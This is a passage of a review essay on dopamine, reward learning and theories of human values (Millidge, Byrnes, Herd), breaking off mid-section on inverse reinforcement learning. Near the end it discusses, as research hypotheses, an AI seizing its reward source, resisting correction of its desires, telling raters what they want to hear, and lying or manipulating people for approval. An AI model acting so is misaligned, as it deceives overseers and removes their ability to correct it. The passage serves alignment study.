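Adding values calculated separately for each reward assumes that the animal can take a different best action for each one, even though it must choose a single action. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) gives an example in which this leads to a bad choice. Going left leads to the most of one juice, and going right leads to the most of another. For an animal that wants both juices equally, going left is really worth 3.5 and going right 4.5. The separately calculated values add up to 5 for each direction, so the animal has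 no reason to prefer going right.

Mahajan and Seymour also simulated learners that value each juice according to how they currently behave, as in the basic version of separate values. When the preferred juice kept changing, a learner pursuing one juice gradually lost what it had learned about the other.

Their solution is to charge the learner a cost for departing from some default way of behaving. The best action's value in the usual equation then gives way to a smoother average:

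V(s) = τ log Σ πd(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

Here πd(a|s) is how often the default behaviour takes action a in state s, and τ (tau) sets the size of the cost. When τ is very small, V(s) is close to the value of the best action, and when τ is very large, it is close to the average under the default behaviour. Values learned separately can combine exactly, but only if the rewards combine by a similar rule instead of the simple weighted sum. This exactness requires changing what the animal is trying to maximize. If the default behaviour follows the animal's own recent choices, the same cost can produce a signal like the action prediction errors that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice.

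### Do dopamine neurons distinguish banana from juice?

If the brain learns separate values, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than another. Millidge and colleagues tested this with existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey. Pictures told the monkey how much juice or banana it was about to get. If all the neurons carried the same prediction error, they should have responded similarly to the monkey's two favourite rewards, the largest amount of juice and the largest piece of banana.

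The correlation between the neurons' responses to the two pictures was close to zero, and seven of the 19 neurons responded differently to value depending on the kind of reward. One neuron fired below its resting rate when the monkey saw that a large piece of banana was coming, as you'd expect if it tracked only juice. But all 19 neurons fired more for rewards the monkey valued more, and most seemed to carry a mixture of signals. In simulations, such mixtures could still train separate values. The evidence is encouraging but thin, as the researchers say.

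In another test, rats pressed one lever for food and another for sugar. After a rat had eaten its fill of one, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose less when the lever for that reward appeared. This happened on the first trial, before the rat could learn that the reward had become less appealing, as we would expect if the brain kept a separate value for each reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salty water reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons under normal conditions, but increased it after the rats had lost sodium. This result is less useful for choosing between the theories, because any theory in which need affects reward predicts it.

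To fit the dopamine results, Millidge and colleagues had to assume that need also affects learning. In this version, a weight scales each prediction error and then scales the update again:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αwᵢ²δᵢ

An animal therefore learns quickly about things it needs and not at all about things with a weight of zero. The rats that hated salt could still learn about it, because their weight of −1 becomes 1 when squared. But Dayan and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats that lacked salt sought it using cues that had meant little to them during training. If the weight for salt was close to zero during training, those rats should have learned almost nothing.

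### Can separate values explain the thirsty rats?

Neither version of separate values explains the incentive-learning experiment, which is a harder test. Suppose the rats' weight for water was 0 when they were hungry and 1 when they were thirsty. In the basic version, the lever gained a value for water during training, whether or not the rats wanted water. The rats should then have favoured the lever as soon as they were thirsty, even if they had never drunk sugar water while thirsty.

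In the version where need affects learning, the lever gained no value for water, because every rat was hungry when it learned to press. This explains why some rats showed no preference, but not why the others did. Those rats had drunk sugar water while thirsty, but they did so before they encountered the lever, and they too learned to press while hungry.

| | No sugar water while thirsty | Sugar water while thirsty, before training |
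|---|---|---|
| What the rats did | No preference | Favoured the lever |
| Separate values, basic version | Favour the lever | Favour the lever |
| Separate values, learning depends on need | No preference | No preference |

The calculation is simplified, since a hungry rat may also be slightly thirsty. Even so, the rats seem to have learned at different times that sugar water is good when they are thirsty and that the lever produces it, and then combined the two. This is easy for a learner that thinks of the drink when it sees the lever, but hard for one that stores only how much water to expect. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals also use model-based learning, so separate values might govern how rats respond to cues while another process chooses which lever to press.

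### Predicting a taste and judging it

Byrnes explains both experiments with his account of the striatum and brainstem. He proposes that the brain computes an overall score for each thought and also has hundreds of small predictors in parts of the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and the lateral septum. Each predictor learns to predict one bodily event or reaction, such as a salty taste or nausea. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions and apply innate rules to them.

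On this account, the salt lever made the rats expect the taste of salt both before and after the injections. An innate rule makes expected salt good when the body lacks it, so the rats approached the lever after the injections. This is very close to the idea of separate values, since in both cases the brain learns that salt is coming and an innate response to need determines its worth. But Byrnes places this judgement in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while Millidge and colleagues suggest that the striatum weights the values, using information about need from dopamine neurons.

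Byrnes explains the thirsty rats' behavior using the overall score instead. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns to give a high score to the thought of drinking it in that state. It later learns that the lever produces sugar water. When it is thirsty again and looks at the lever, it thinks of the drink, and that thought gets a high score. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty can also think of the drink, but the thought has no special appeal.

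Byrnes objects to Dayan and Berridge's use of "model-based" for the salt result because he thinks the term lumps together a learned model of the world and an innate rule such as "if I lack salt and am about to taste some, that's good". The rule makes no predictions, and a rat couldn't use it to find salt. He is right about the rule, but the rats also had to learn that the lever meant salt, and Dayan and Berridge had this learning in mind.

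### Delay and distraction

Both experiments changed what the rats needed, but the need affected behaviour immediately in only one of them. Byrnes thinks the main reason is timing. He suggests that predictions of bodily events fade quickly if there is a delay or a distraction before the event, while the overall score fades much more slowly. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. A rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to where the drink arrived, and open a flap.

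Suppose a taste prediction keeps 30% of its strength for each step before the taste, and the overall score keeps 90%. One step away, the taste prediction is at 0.3 and the score is at 0.9. Three steps away, the score is still at 0.73, but the taste prediction has fallen to about 0.03, which is too weak to affect behaviour much. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Some of the best evidence comes from the flap. Besides the full rats described earlier, which kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap, Balleine's 1992 experiment included rats trained while full and tested while hungry. These rats pressed slowly but opened the flap often. In both groups, the change in need immediately affected how often the rats opened the flap to reach the food, but not how often they pressed the lever a few steps earlier. The smell of food might have explained this, but a more careful experiment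 in 1995 confirmed that experience of the food in the new state mattered more for actions with a distant outcome than for those with an immediate one.

Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

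One experiment seems to count against Byrnes's explanation, because rats that lacked salt for the first time pressed a lever more even though the salt had been some distance from it. Dickinson and Nicholas investigated this in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified description, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door occasionally opened by itself. For the others it was the reverse. When the rats later lacked salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, even though pressing it had only ever led to plain water for one group.

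So the rats' reason for pressing the lever wasn't that they expected it to bring salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made them expect salt, that this encouraged them to do whatever came to mind, and that pressing the lever was the obvious thing to try. A planner that knew what the lever did would have pressed it more in the first group. A learner with a separate salt value for each action would have done the same, but not one with a single salt value for the whole cage.

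The two main experiments differed in the needs and drinks involved as well as in timing. Byrnes thinks rats would still need incentive learning if the delayed reward were salt, though he bases this on his reading of the literature. An experimenter could test the effect of timing directly by squirting sugar water into a rat's mouth as soon as it pressed the lever. If Byrnes is right, thirsty rats should then favour the lever even if they have never drunk sugar water while thirsty.

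### Storing what comes next

The successor representation, mentioned earlier, can also cope with changing needs. For every state s, the learner stores how often it expects to visit each other state s′ in the future, with later visits counting for less. If this number is M(s,s′), the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)r(s′)

The learner can train M by temporal-difference learning, counting visits to a state as it would normally count rewards. It would pass the salt test the same way it passes outcome devaluation but, as with the other explanations, something else has to supply salt's new value.

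Separate values are a compressed form of this. The salt value of a state is what you get by adding up the salt in all the states expected to follow:

Vᵢ(s) = Σ M(s,s′)rᵢ(s′)

Millidge and colleagues compared the successor representation with a learner that stores separate values for each kind of object. They tested both in a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, where the object worth finding kept changing. Both learners adapted about equally well, but the successor representation had to store 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, compared with 36 × 3 = 108 for the separate values.

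This saving makes the method less flexible, because separate values can adapt only to changes in the weights. If a rat has a single value for all food and one food makes it ill, it can't lower the value of only the lever that delivers that food. A rat with a successor representation can, because the representation stores that food as a separate state. But the representation can't adapt to a change in the route between states, as in the earlier example of the maze with moved walls.

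*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how researchers have used this weakness to test whether people rely on a successor representation. People first see two sequences, A → C → E and B → D → F. Suppose the first ends in a reward of 10 and the second in a reward of 1. People then see only the later parts, starting from C and D, with one change. Either the two rewards swap, or the sequences cross over, so that C leads to F and D leads to E. Finally, people choose between A and B. In both cases B is now better.

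| Learner | Rewards swap | Sequences cross over |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Still chooses A | Still chooses A |
| Successor representation | Switches to B | Still chooses A |
| Full world model | Switches to B | Switches to B |

The successor representation fails when the sequences cross over because its entry for A still contains E, which is still worth 10. Momennejad and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2017. People adjusted better when the rewards changed than when the sequences did, which we would expect if they used a successor representation but not if they planned fully. But they still adjusted somewhat when the sequences changed, so they probably combined stored predictions with some planning or replay.

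Separate values can't explain these results. Money is the only kind of reward here, and people want it as much as before. Only its location has changed, so A would keep its old value of 10 in both cases. People must therefore have some other way of coping with changes in the world, since separate values only help when needs change.

### Do these methods have a model?

Separate values don't meet Daw's definition of model-based learning, which Millidge and colleagues follow, because the learner predicts only how much salt it will get in total, not that a squirt of salt follows the lever. Dayan and Berridge call a learner model-based if it predicts what an outcome is and not just how good it was, which a separate value for salt arguably does. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about what "model-based" means, like the one between Byrnes and Millidge.

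Arguably, both methods contain some knowledge of the world, but only the successor representation stores which states will follow, which makes it closer to a world model. It still leaves out the order of events and how the animal could change them, and its predictions hold only while the animal keeps behaving the same way.

There is also the factual question of how much detail about the outcome a cue brings back. Suppose one lever predicts salt water flavoured with almond and another predicts salt water flavoured with banana. After training, the experimenter pairs the almond flavour with illness, away from the levers, and then deprives the rats of salt. If a lever makes a rat expect only an amount of salt, the rat should find both levers equally attractive. If it also brings back the particular flavour, the rat should prefer the banana lever.

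### Flies, and rats without a neocortex

Millidge and colleagues also argue from evolution. Every animal has to adjust its behaviour to its needs, and fruit flies do this without a cortex. Their learning about smells and rewards depends on the mushroom body. Some of its cells carry information from the senses, and its output neurons lie in separate compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons. Different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. This looks very much like a circuit in which each compartment learns to predict a separate kind of reward. The fly circuit fits the simplest version of the theory better than the monkey's dopamine neurons do, since most of those carried a mixture.

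This is good evidence that an animal doesn't need a cortex to take its needs into account, and that a fairly simple circuit could do it. It is weaker evidence about the salt experiment, because a fly that seeks water when it is thirsty has usually been thirsty before and could have learned what water is worth in that state. An animal without a cortex might also still have a model, since a small brain might store simple knowledge of what follows what in another structure.

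In a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill, which Dayan and Berridge cite, rats that had lost their neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, could still use what they had learned about salt when they began to need it. This makes it unlikely that such rats depend on planning in the prefrontal cortex. The result fits separate values well, and also fits Byrnes's innate rules if his predictors can learn from inputs that don't come from the neocortex. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the simple prediction "this cue means salt" may lie beneath the cortex, and don't take the result as evidence against a model. If the prediction does lie there, even the division-of-labour view would have to allow some knowledge of the world outside the cortex.

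## What are human values on each view?

A rat can come to want salt because an innate rule makes salt good when its body runs short. People can't come to value honesty in quite the same way, because they have no sense organ that detects it. Suppose a shopper gets ten pounds too much in change and gives it back, though the cashier hasn't noticed and nobody else will. Millidge, Byrnes and Herd each have a theory of why people do things like this, based on how they think the brain learns from reward.

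"Values" can mean everything a person wants, or only what she would name as her deepest values if asked, perhaps after some thought. The shopper wants the ten pounds and wants to be honest, so both are values in the broad sense, but she would probably name only honesty. Byrnes, who draws this distinction, thinks the broad sense raises a question about brain algorithms, while the narrow sense also involves philosophy. Millidge writes mainly about the narrow sense, which explains some of the difference between their views.

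### Millidge: a concept from culture that reward marks as good

Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) starts from model-free learning, which he attributes to the basal ganglia. This learning strengthens whatever has worked before. Suppose the shopper learned as a child to own up at home, where her parents praised her for it, and to keep quiet at school, where her friends laughed at anyone who did own up. Nothing in the learning rule compares the two habits, so she could keep both.

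Millidge builds on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms through reward and becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Millidge thinks the shards that matter most for values are habits of thought, not behaviour.

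But a set of habits doesn't amount to valuing honesty. Millidge thinks people get most of their values from elsewhere, because innate rewards give little guidance to someone who is fed, warm and safe. When she chooses what to do, she tends to rely on what she thinks she *should* do, which comes largely from her culture.

In his account, the cortex learns the concept of honesty as it learns other concepts, by predicting what the person will see and hear. People talk about honesty a lot, parents teach it, and it helps to explain how others behave. A con artist can have the concept too, and may understand it better than most people. Honesty starts to matter to the shopper when her reward model, a learned estimate of how rewarding things are, gives it a high value. It gained that value because people praised her for telling the truth, scolded her for lying, and linked honesty in conversation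 with words such as "good" and "right", which already had a high value. Now her cortex recognizes keeping the money as dishonest, and her reward model gives that plan a low value.

Her prefrontal cortex may also have learned to predict what an honest person would do and to use that prediction as a plan. Millidge thinks signals from the cortex to the dopamine system can also act as rewards. If so, acting honestly could strengthen her honesty even when nobody praises her.

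The reward model doesn't have to learn about every concept separately. Millidge suggests that the cortex represents concepts roughly as points in a space, with related ones close together, and that value spreads between neighbours. In a simple version, a concept has coordinates x₁ and x₂, and its value is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where reward has trained the weights w₁ and w₂. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. If honesty is at (1, 0), its value is 1, and a tax policy at (0.2, 0.9) has a value of 0.2. If politicians keep calling the policy "the honest choice", the cortex learns that the two go together, and the policy might move to (0.7, 0.6). Its value rises to 0.7, although the shopper has had no new reward and heard no argument for it. Millidge thinks much propaganda works this way. He also thinks it explains why people's opinions on logically separate political questions tend to come in bundles.

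If the shopper pockets the money, a habit trained by more basic rewards may have overridden her stated values. A habit of thought can also persist after the value behind it is gone, as when someone leaves a religion but still judges people by its rules. Because every part of the system keeps learning, her values can change when she moves to a different culture or reads a persuasive book.

Millidge concludes that there is no coherent set of human values for philosophers to discover. He compares the search for one to linguists' attempts to write a grammar that captures every quirk of a language. Byrnes saw no particular reason to expect the search to succeed, but he thought Millidge's conclusion was too strong because nothing proves that the search must fail. Millidge accepted the point, though he still gives the search very low odds of success. He presents his whole account as a hypothesis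 that goes well beyond the evidence.

### Byrnes: innate drives that become desires

Byrnes starts from the brain's reward function, the innate rules that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his theory as dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that trains it.

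In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes pictures this as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon compares how much the agent wanted something with the reward that followed, and uses the difference, the reward prediction error, to adjust the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about. It does this without understanding the world. The agent ends up with desires about things in its world model, and it plans how to fulfil them.

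The demon's edits don't have to be consistent, because the same action can bring different thoughts to mind. The shopper might find "ten pounds for nothing" appealing and "taking ten pounds from the cashier" unappealing, so her choice depends partly on how she thinks about the action.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) explains where a desire for honesty could come from. He proposes that people have several innate social rewards, including Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that someone you like or admire feels good about *you*. A girl whose mother is pleased when she tells the truth gets Approval Reward. Later she gets it just by imagining how her mother would react, and eventually she takes pride in being an honest person.

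Pride can also grow out of something a person already enjoys. Someone who loves wine tends to admire wine experts, and then feels proud of becoming one. Byrnes thinks his own honesty grew in a similar way from a dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things. Pride fits what he noticed about himself better than fear of getting caught, which he had thought was his main motive. He worries about lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it. This is one man's introspection, though, and he says he may not be typical.

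Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking that even a desire for justice must start with innate drives. MuZero is a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. If programmers set its reward to zero, it will act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. A world model describes how things are, which doesn't by itself make anything worth wanting. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression.

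The MuZero argument shows that a learner needs some source of value, which Millidge accepts, but not that people have an innate reward for approval. A child might learn to value approval because it tends to come with food, warmth and safety. Herd thinks an innate reward for approval probably exists, but he looked for hard evidence and found none. Another researcher doubted that learning from innate rewards could explain all human desires, and cited the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed as poor fits.

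Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) discusses the common feeling that desires people endorse, such as the desire to be honest, have a different origin from urges, such as the urge to pocket the money. Byrnes thinks both grow out of the same reward function. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's example of someone who enjoys the idea of studying Swahili but not the studying itself, and so keeps intending to study and never does. Byrnes suggests that people's wishes about what to want come disproportionately from the drive for social status, while their everyday desires come from hundreds of sources. If so, what people say they value will look more coherent than what they do.

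### Herd: the critic's estimates

Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) makes the simplest proposal, that a person's values may be almost exactly what reinforcement learning researchers mean by "value", a critic's estimate of discounted future reward. The shopper values honesty if her critic gives a high score to the thought of giving the money back. In the strongest version of the theory, that thought triggers a release of dopamine. Herd's own example is freedom, but his theory also covers small things, so a programmer's wish to finish writing a function differs from her love of freedom only in degree. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* likewise defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

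The evidence for this is indirect. Most of the good recordings come from animals waiting a few seconds for food or drink. In people, brain scans show similar responses to money and to social rewards. Monkeys' dopamine neurons also respond to information about a coming drink of water, even when it can't change how much the monkeys will get. Herd says all of this evidence is consistent with his theory but doesn't demonstrate it.

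Herd has to explain why people don't just sit and think about freedom if the thought of it is rewarding. He says the critic learns to distinguish imagining something from having a plan to get it. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about dinner will be hungry in the evening, and her critic will learn from that. A commenter doubted this was enough and argued that only innate social and survival rewards can keep such a critic in check. Herd agreed that real rewards have to outweigh imagined ones. This brings him closer to Byrnes, because abstract values then need innate rewards to stay stable.

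Herd also points out that dopamine responses depend on recent experience. Four food pellets produce a strong response in an animal that has never had more than four, but a response only about 40% as strong in one that recently had ten. People with a critic like this wouldn't be maximizing any single quantity, because which outcomes counted as good would depend on their history.

### Are innate drives quiet when people are comfortable?

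Byrnes and another commenter objected to Millidge's idea that innate rewards give little guidance once basic needs are met. Byrnes pointed out that people who are warm and well fed still want their friends to think well of them, a desire he puts in the same category as wanting food when hungry. The other commenter argued that evolution had to supply drives for reproduction as well as survival, and that these probably include a drive for status.

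Millidge agreed that status brings innate rewards, but said culture determines how people earn it, so the same drive can lead to very different behaviour. He also doubted that the drive for status explains almost everything people do. Byrnes agreed that it doesn't explain that much directly. He said his wish to act with integrity grew out of social drives, but is now a desire in its own right that affects him even when he is sure nobody will find out.

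They therefore mostly agree on why the shopper returns the money, but Millidge still thinks the concepts in the cortex and the learned reward model are more important to study than the innate drives. The other commenter questioned whether those concepts are independent of reward, since reward influences what a person learns about. Another added that babies look at faces long before they need to recognize people. Millidge replied that this mainly speeds up learning, and that people would form a concept of faces anyway. The rat experiments with neutral cues give the objection some support. If dopamine helps teach the brain which events go together, it could help shape the concept of honesty as well as the value people place on it.

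### Do people's stated values reflect what they care about?

The same commenter doubted that the values people put into words are their deepest ones. The part of the mind that explains a person's behaviour also keeps track of social rules, so its answers may mostly reflect the ideas that spread best. For example, an ideology can direct someone's compassion towards recruiting more members. Millidge agreed that this happens but didn't think it was necessarily bad, because any outside goal has to attach to a motive the person already has.

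That is a reasonable account of how the shopper came to be honest, but it doesn't show that she would still care about honesty if she understood where the value came from. Millidge said he wasn't sure whether such values would survive reflection.

Byrnes had a related doubt about tying values to language, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and some find it hard to say what they value at all. Millidge explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in the cortex, which language shapes and which mostly correspond to words.

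### Can people pursue a single goal?

Millidge argues that people don't maximize any fixed measure of how good the world is, since they often don't know what they want, contradict themselves and act against their principles. A commenter replied that this describes average people better than reflective, ambitious ones, and gave startup founders and professional athletes as examples of people who pursue their goals very hard. The commenter also reported having a fairly definite aim for the whole future of humanity, which was whatever people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

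Millidge answered that he was describing how the brain works, and that a brain without a built-in maximizer can still learn to approximate one. He thinks even the most driven people are closer to the average person than to a true maximizer. He also argued that the commenter's example supports his theory, because nobody has an innate reward for what humanity would want if it knew more, so the commenter's brain must have attached value to a very abstract concept. This is a good answer about the brain, but it weakens his original claim that people don't optimize strongly for much beyond their basic drives.

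### Why don't people want heroin?

Herd's theory faces a different objection. Heroin would strongly activate almost anyone's reward system, but most people don't want to take it. A commenter argued that this aversion comes from a lifetime of learned behaviour, and that someone who examined only a person's reward circuits would conclude that the person valued heroin.

Herd replied that the critic also scores the consequences a person imagines. Suppose the pleasure scores 8 and the addiction −20. If the person thinks of both, the total is −12, but if they think only of the pleasure, it is 8. Their world model and habits of thought determine which outcomes they consider. Herd accepted that adult values result from a great deal of learning between these systems.

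Part of the objection confuses reward with value. The reward from heroin is what a person's brain would register if she took it, while the critic's score is what she has learned to expect, and most people have never tried the drug. So the example doesn't refute Herd's theory, but it does show that a person's values can't be determined from the critic alone. Herd also acknowledges that people can act out of habit without using the critic. If habits come from repetition, as Collins's results suggest, a person can regularly do something even though her critic gives it a low score.

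### Does a learner come to want reward itself?

If learning from reward made the shopper want reward above everything else, honesty would only be a means to reward, and she would give up honesty as soon as she found an easier way to get it. An AI system that wanted reward in this way might take control of whatever delivers the reward. Millidge's hope of attaching behaviour to a concept such as honesty would then fail, and so would Byrnes's hope of designing a better reward function.

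Turner, one of the two researchers behind shard theory, argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect this, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking doesn't have to be about reward. A child whose parents praise her for telling the truth can become more truthful without ever forming the goal of getting praise.

Byrnes had made a similar argument about brains. He uses "wireheading" for pursuing the reward signal itself, and distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, where a person wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, where she wants nothing else. Almost everyone seems to have at most the weak drive. One reason could be that whatever predicts a reward first tends to keep the credit. A child learns that candy predicts a reward. When she learns years later that candy causes certain signals in her brain, the candy already predicts the reward, so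 the blocking effect keeps the idea of those signals from gaining value. Another possible reason is that credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the reward.

A learner that wants something other than reward also has a reason to avoid reward that would change what it wants, much as a person who loves her children might stay away from heroin. It has the same reason to resist correction. Byrnes expects such an agent to try by default to stop the demon from editing its desires, unless it comes to approve of the editing.

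One AI researcher objected to Turner's argument on the grounds that a system that understands the world well will get more reward if it aims at reward directly, so training should gradually favour that aim. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and the rater is mistaken about five. An honest system earns 95 points, while a system that predicts what the rater wants to hear earns 100. The blocking effect protects honesty on the 95 questions where the system already expects honest answers to be rewarded. On the other five, the system expects a reward of 1 for the honest answer but gets 0, so the prediction error δ is −1 and honesty loses value.

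So a learner doesn't automatically come to want reward, but mistakes in the reward can make this more likely. Much depends on how often the mistakes happen and whether the learner ever tries the dishonest answer and gets rewarded for it.

### What do the authors conclude for AI?

In 2023 Millidge expected AI systems trained on human writing to learn human value concepts, since he thinks people learn them in much the same way. He thought GPT-4 already knew a lot about these concepts, and that using reward to make a system act on them was the harder problem. His impression of ChatGPT at the time was that it applied its training to political topics its raters had probably never covered, which was encouraging, but that users could still sometimes trick it into ignoring its rules. He also thought a system's values would have to withstand attempts to exploit them and remain stable if the system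 improved itself. He argued that a perfect match with human values is impossible because people's own values don't fully agree or cohere, and that safety depends on how much error the world can tolerate.

Millidge (2025), in *Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?*, favours giving AI systems values from a public constitution over having them obey whoever controls them. This fits his view that language can express values well enough to teach them. A commenter on *Model integrity MAI on value alignment* argues for obedience instead, because people can correct a system that follows instructions, while a system with the wrong values will pursue them.

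Byrnes writes about a different kind of AI, one that would learn throughout its life as a brain does. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that researchers who work on both AI and neuroscience study almost every part of reinforcement learning except the reward function. In his 2026 notes, he calls the choice of reward function by far the most important way to influence what a brain-like AI would want.

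Byrnes wouldn't copy human drives exactly; he would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering, for example. Sympathy Reward alone might produce an AI that drugged everyone to keep them happy, so he would add something like Approval Reward to encourage honesty and respect for what people want. But an AI that wanted approval might lie or manipulate people to get it. So he prefers to build honesty from a dislike of confusion, which is how he thinks his own honesty developed.

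Byrnes worries most about what such an AI would do in the shopper's position. People may be honest partly because there is always a slight chance of getting caught, and a very powerful AI could find lies that no one would detect. He wavered on this before concluding that pride in being honest can survive without any risk of discovery, but only if the system develops it in the right way. He thinks the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction anyway, and offers his plan as better than none.

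These conclusions differ partly because Byrnes and Millidge expect different kinds of AI. In 2023 Byrnes said he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he shared what he took to be Millidge's expectations. Millidge replied that their views might not be so different, since he expected a language model to form the core of a larger system trained by reinforcement learning. In the title of a July 2026 post, Byrnes wrote that language models "are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL", so he still doesn't see them as the brain-like systems he is worried about.

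Herd saw the critic as a convenient place to set an AI's values. Programmers could get the system to think about human flourishing and then raise the critic's score for whatever concepts were active. They would still have to decide what to ask for, make sure the system had the right concept in mind, and keep its values from drifting later. Herd has since written about systems built on language models, warning in the title of a 2025 post that they may "reason about [their] goals and discover misalignments by default".

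### Which conclusions depend on the neuroscience?

The argument about wanting reward is about learning rules, so it holds whether or not the basal ganglia are model-free. Byrnes's case for careful reward design is also fairly independent of that dispute, because it applies to any AI that gets its goals from reward. But whether human social drives are a good template depends on his theory of how they work, which is still a proposal.

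Herd's account of people depends more on the details of the brain. If habits don't use values, a higher score for honesty would change a person's plans but not her old habits. If the brain has several critics, no single score would be enough. Engineers could still build an AI with one critic that controls everything it does, even if the brain has no such critic.

Researchers can test whether language models have human value concepts without knowing anything about the striatum. But Millidge also cites people as evidence that reward can make a learner care about an abstract concept, and that argument depends on how the brain works. If Byrnes is right, people come to care about honesty because they have innate social drives, and an AI without such drives might understand honesty without caring about it.

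## Which of a person's choices should a model of their values trust?

A person's choices are evidence of what they value. But people also act out of habit, give in to temptation and make mistakes, so some choices are better evidence than others. If the brain has separate systems for habit and planning, one option is to trust only the choices that come from planning.

### Can the planner's values stand alone?

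Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI safety, suggested this in 2012 in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*. He described three systems that assign value and contribute to choice. One plans, one repeats what has worked before, and the third, which psychologists call Pavlovian, consists of innate reactions such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain. These reactions can go badly wrong. Animals keep walking towards food even when an experimenter makes it move away as they approach and come closer if they retreat.

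Muehlhauser thought that people might, on reflection, reject the valuations of habit and innate reaction as approximations that take little computation, and accept those of the planning system as their own. This would help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Muehlhauser was tentative because nobody knew whether the planning system had a consistent set of values.

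Yudkowsky was wary of such a convenient answer, and imagined someone announcing afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. The main objection to the proposal came from a commenter, who asked where the planner gets its final goals. As Byrnes argued using MuZero, a world model doesn't by itself make anything worth wanting. A planner without innate reactions could predict an evening of conversation with a friend but would have no reason to prefer it to an evening alone. Planners also use cached values where they stop searching, as in the chess example.

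A weaker version of the proposal could avoid this objection. A modeller could keep the value of every outcome, whatever its source, and discard only the stored values of actions. The pleasure of a friend's company would then count, but the habitual urge to walk to the candy shelf would not. This doesn't work as well for someone who values keeping a promise for its own sake. The modeller could list "I kept my promise" as an outcome, but then they could describe almost any action as an outcome.

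Another commenter pointed out that evolution shaped the behaviour of the whole animal, so the planner's values might be badly wrong on their own. Suppose an outcome ought to be worth 20, and innate reactions have always supplied 15 of that. The planner would need to supply only 5, so a model built from the planner alone would undervalue the outcome by three-quarters.

If the brain has only one system, as Byrnes thinks, there is no planner to single out. The same striatum scores the thought of walking to the shelf and the thought of the candy. The proposal then becomes to trust what a person prefers while she has the outcome in mind. That rule is still useful, but it leaves some conflicts unresolved. The shopper who was given too much change has the outcome in mind whether she thinks of it as free money or as the cashier's loss.

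### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and shows that economists had independently developed something very similar.

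Most versions assume that people usually choose the better action but sometimes slip:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum runs over every available action b. β (beta) describes how reliable the person is. She chooses at random when β = 0 and always takes the action with the highest value when β is very large. The algorithm tries different rewards, works out the values Q that follow from each, and keeps the reward that makes the person's actual choices most probable.

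A reward is more useful than a record of behaviour because researchers can use it to predict what people would do in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe how economists used Danish car purchases to estimate what drivers wanted, then predicted the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. In the largest application they know of, Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers usually have a destination in mind, though, so it is fairly safe to assume that they are planning, and much less safe to assume this of people choosing snacks.

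### A bowl of sweets

Suppose a woman walks past a bowl of sweets ten times and takes one on eight of those times, mostly out of habit. When someone holds out the bowl and asks if she would like one, she says no.

Let u be the value of taking a sweet minus the value of leaving it, and let β = 1. If she plans every choice, the chance that she takes a sweet is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Setting this to 0.8 gives u = ln 4, or about 1.39, a strong preference for sweets. Adding her refusal to the data as an eleventh choice lowers the estimate only to 0.98.

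Now suppose that habit decides on a share h of the passes, and that she always takes a sweet when it does. On the other passes she chooses as before, so

0.8 = h + (1 − h) / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The passes alone can't determine both h and u. Every row of this table fits them equally well.

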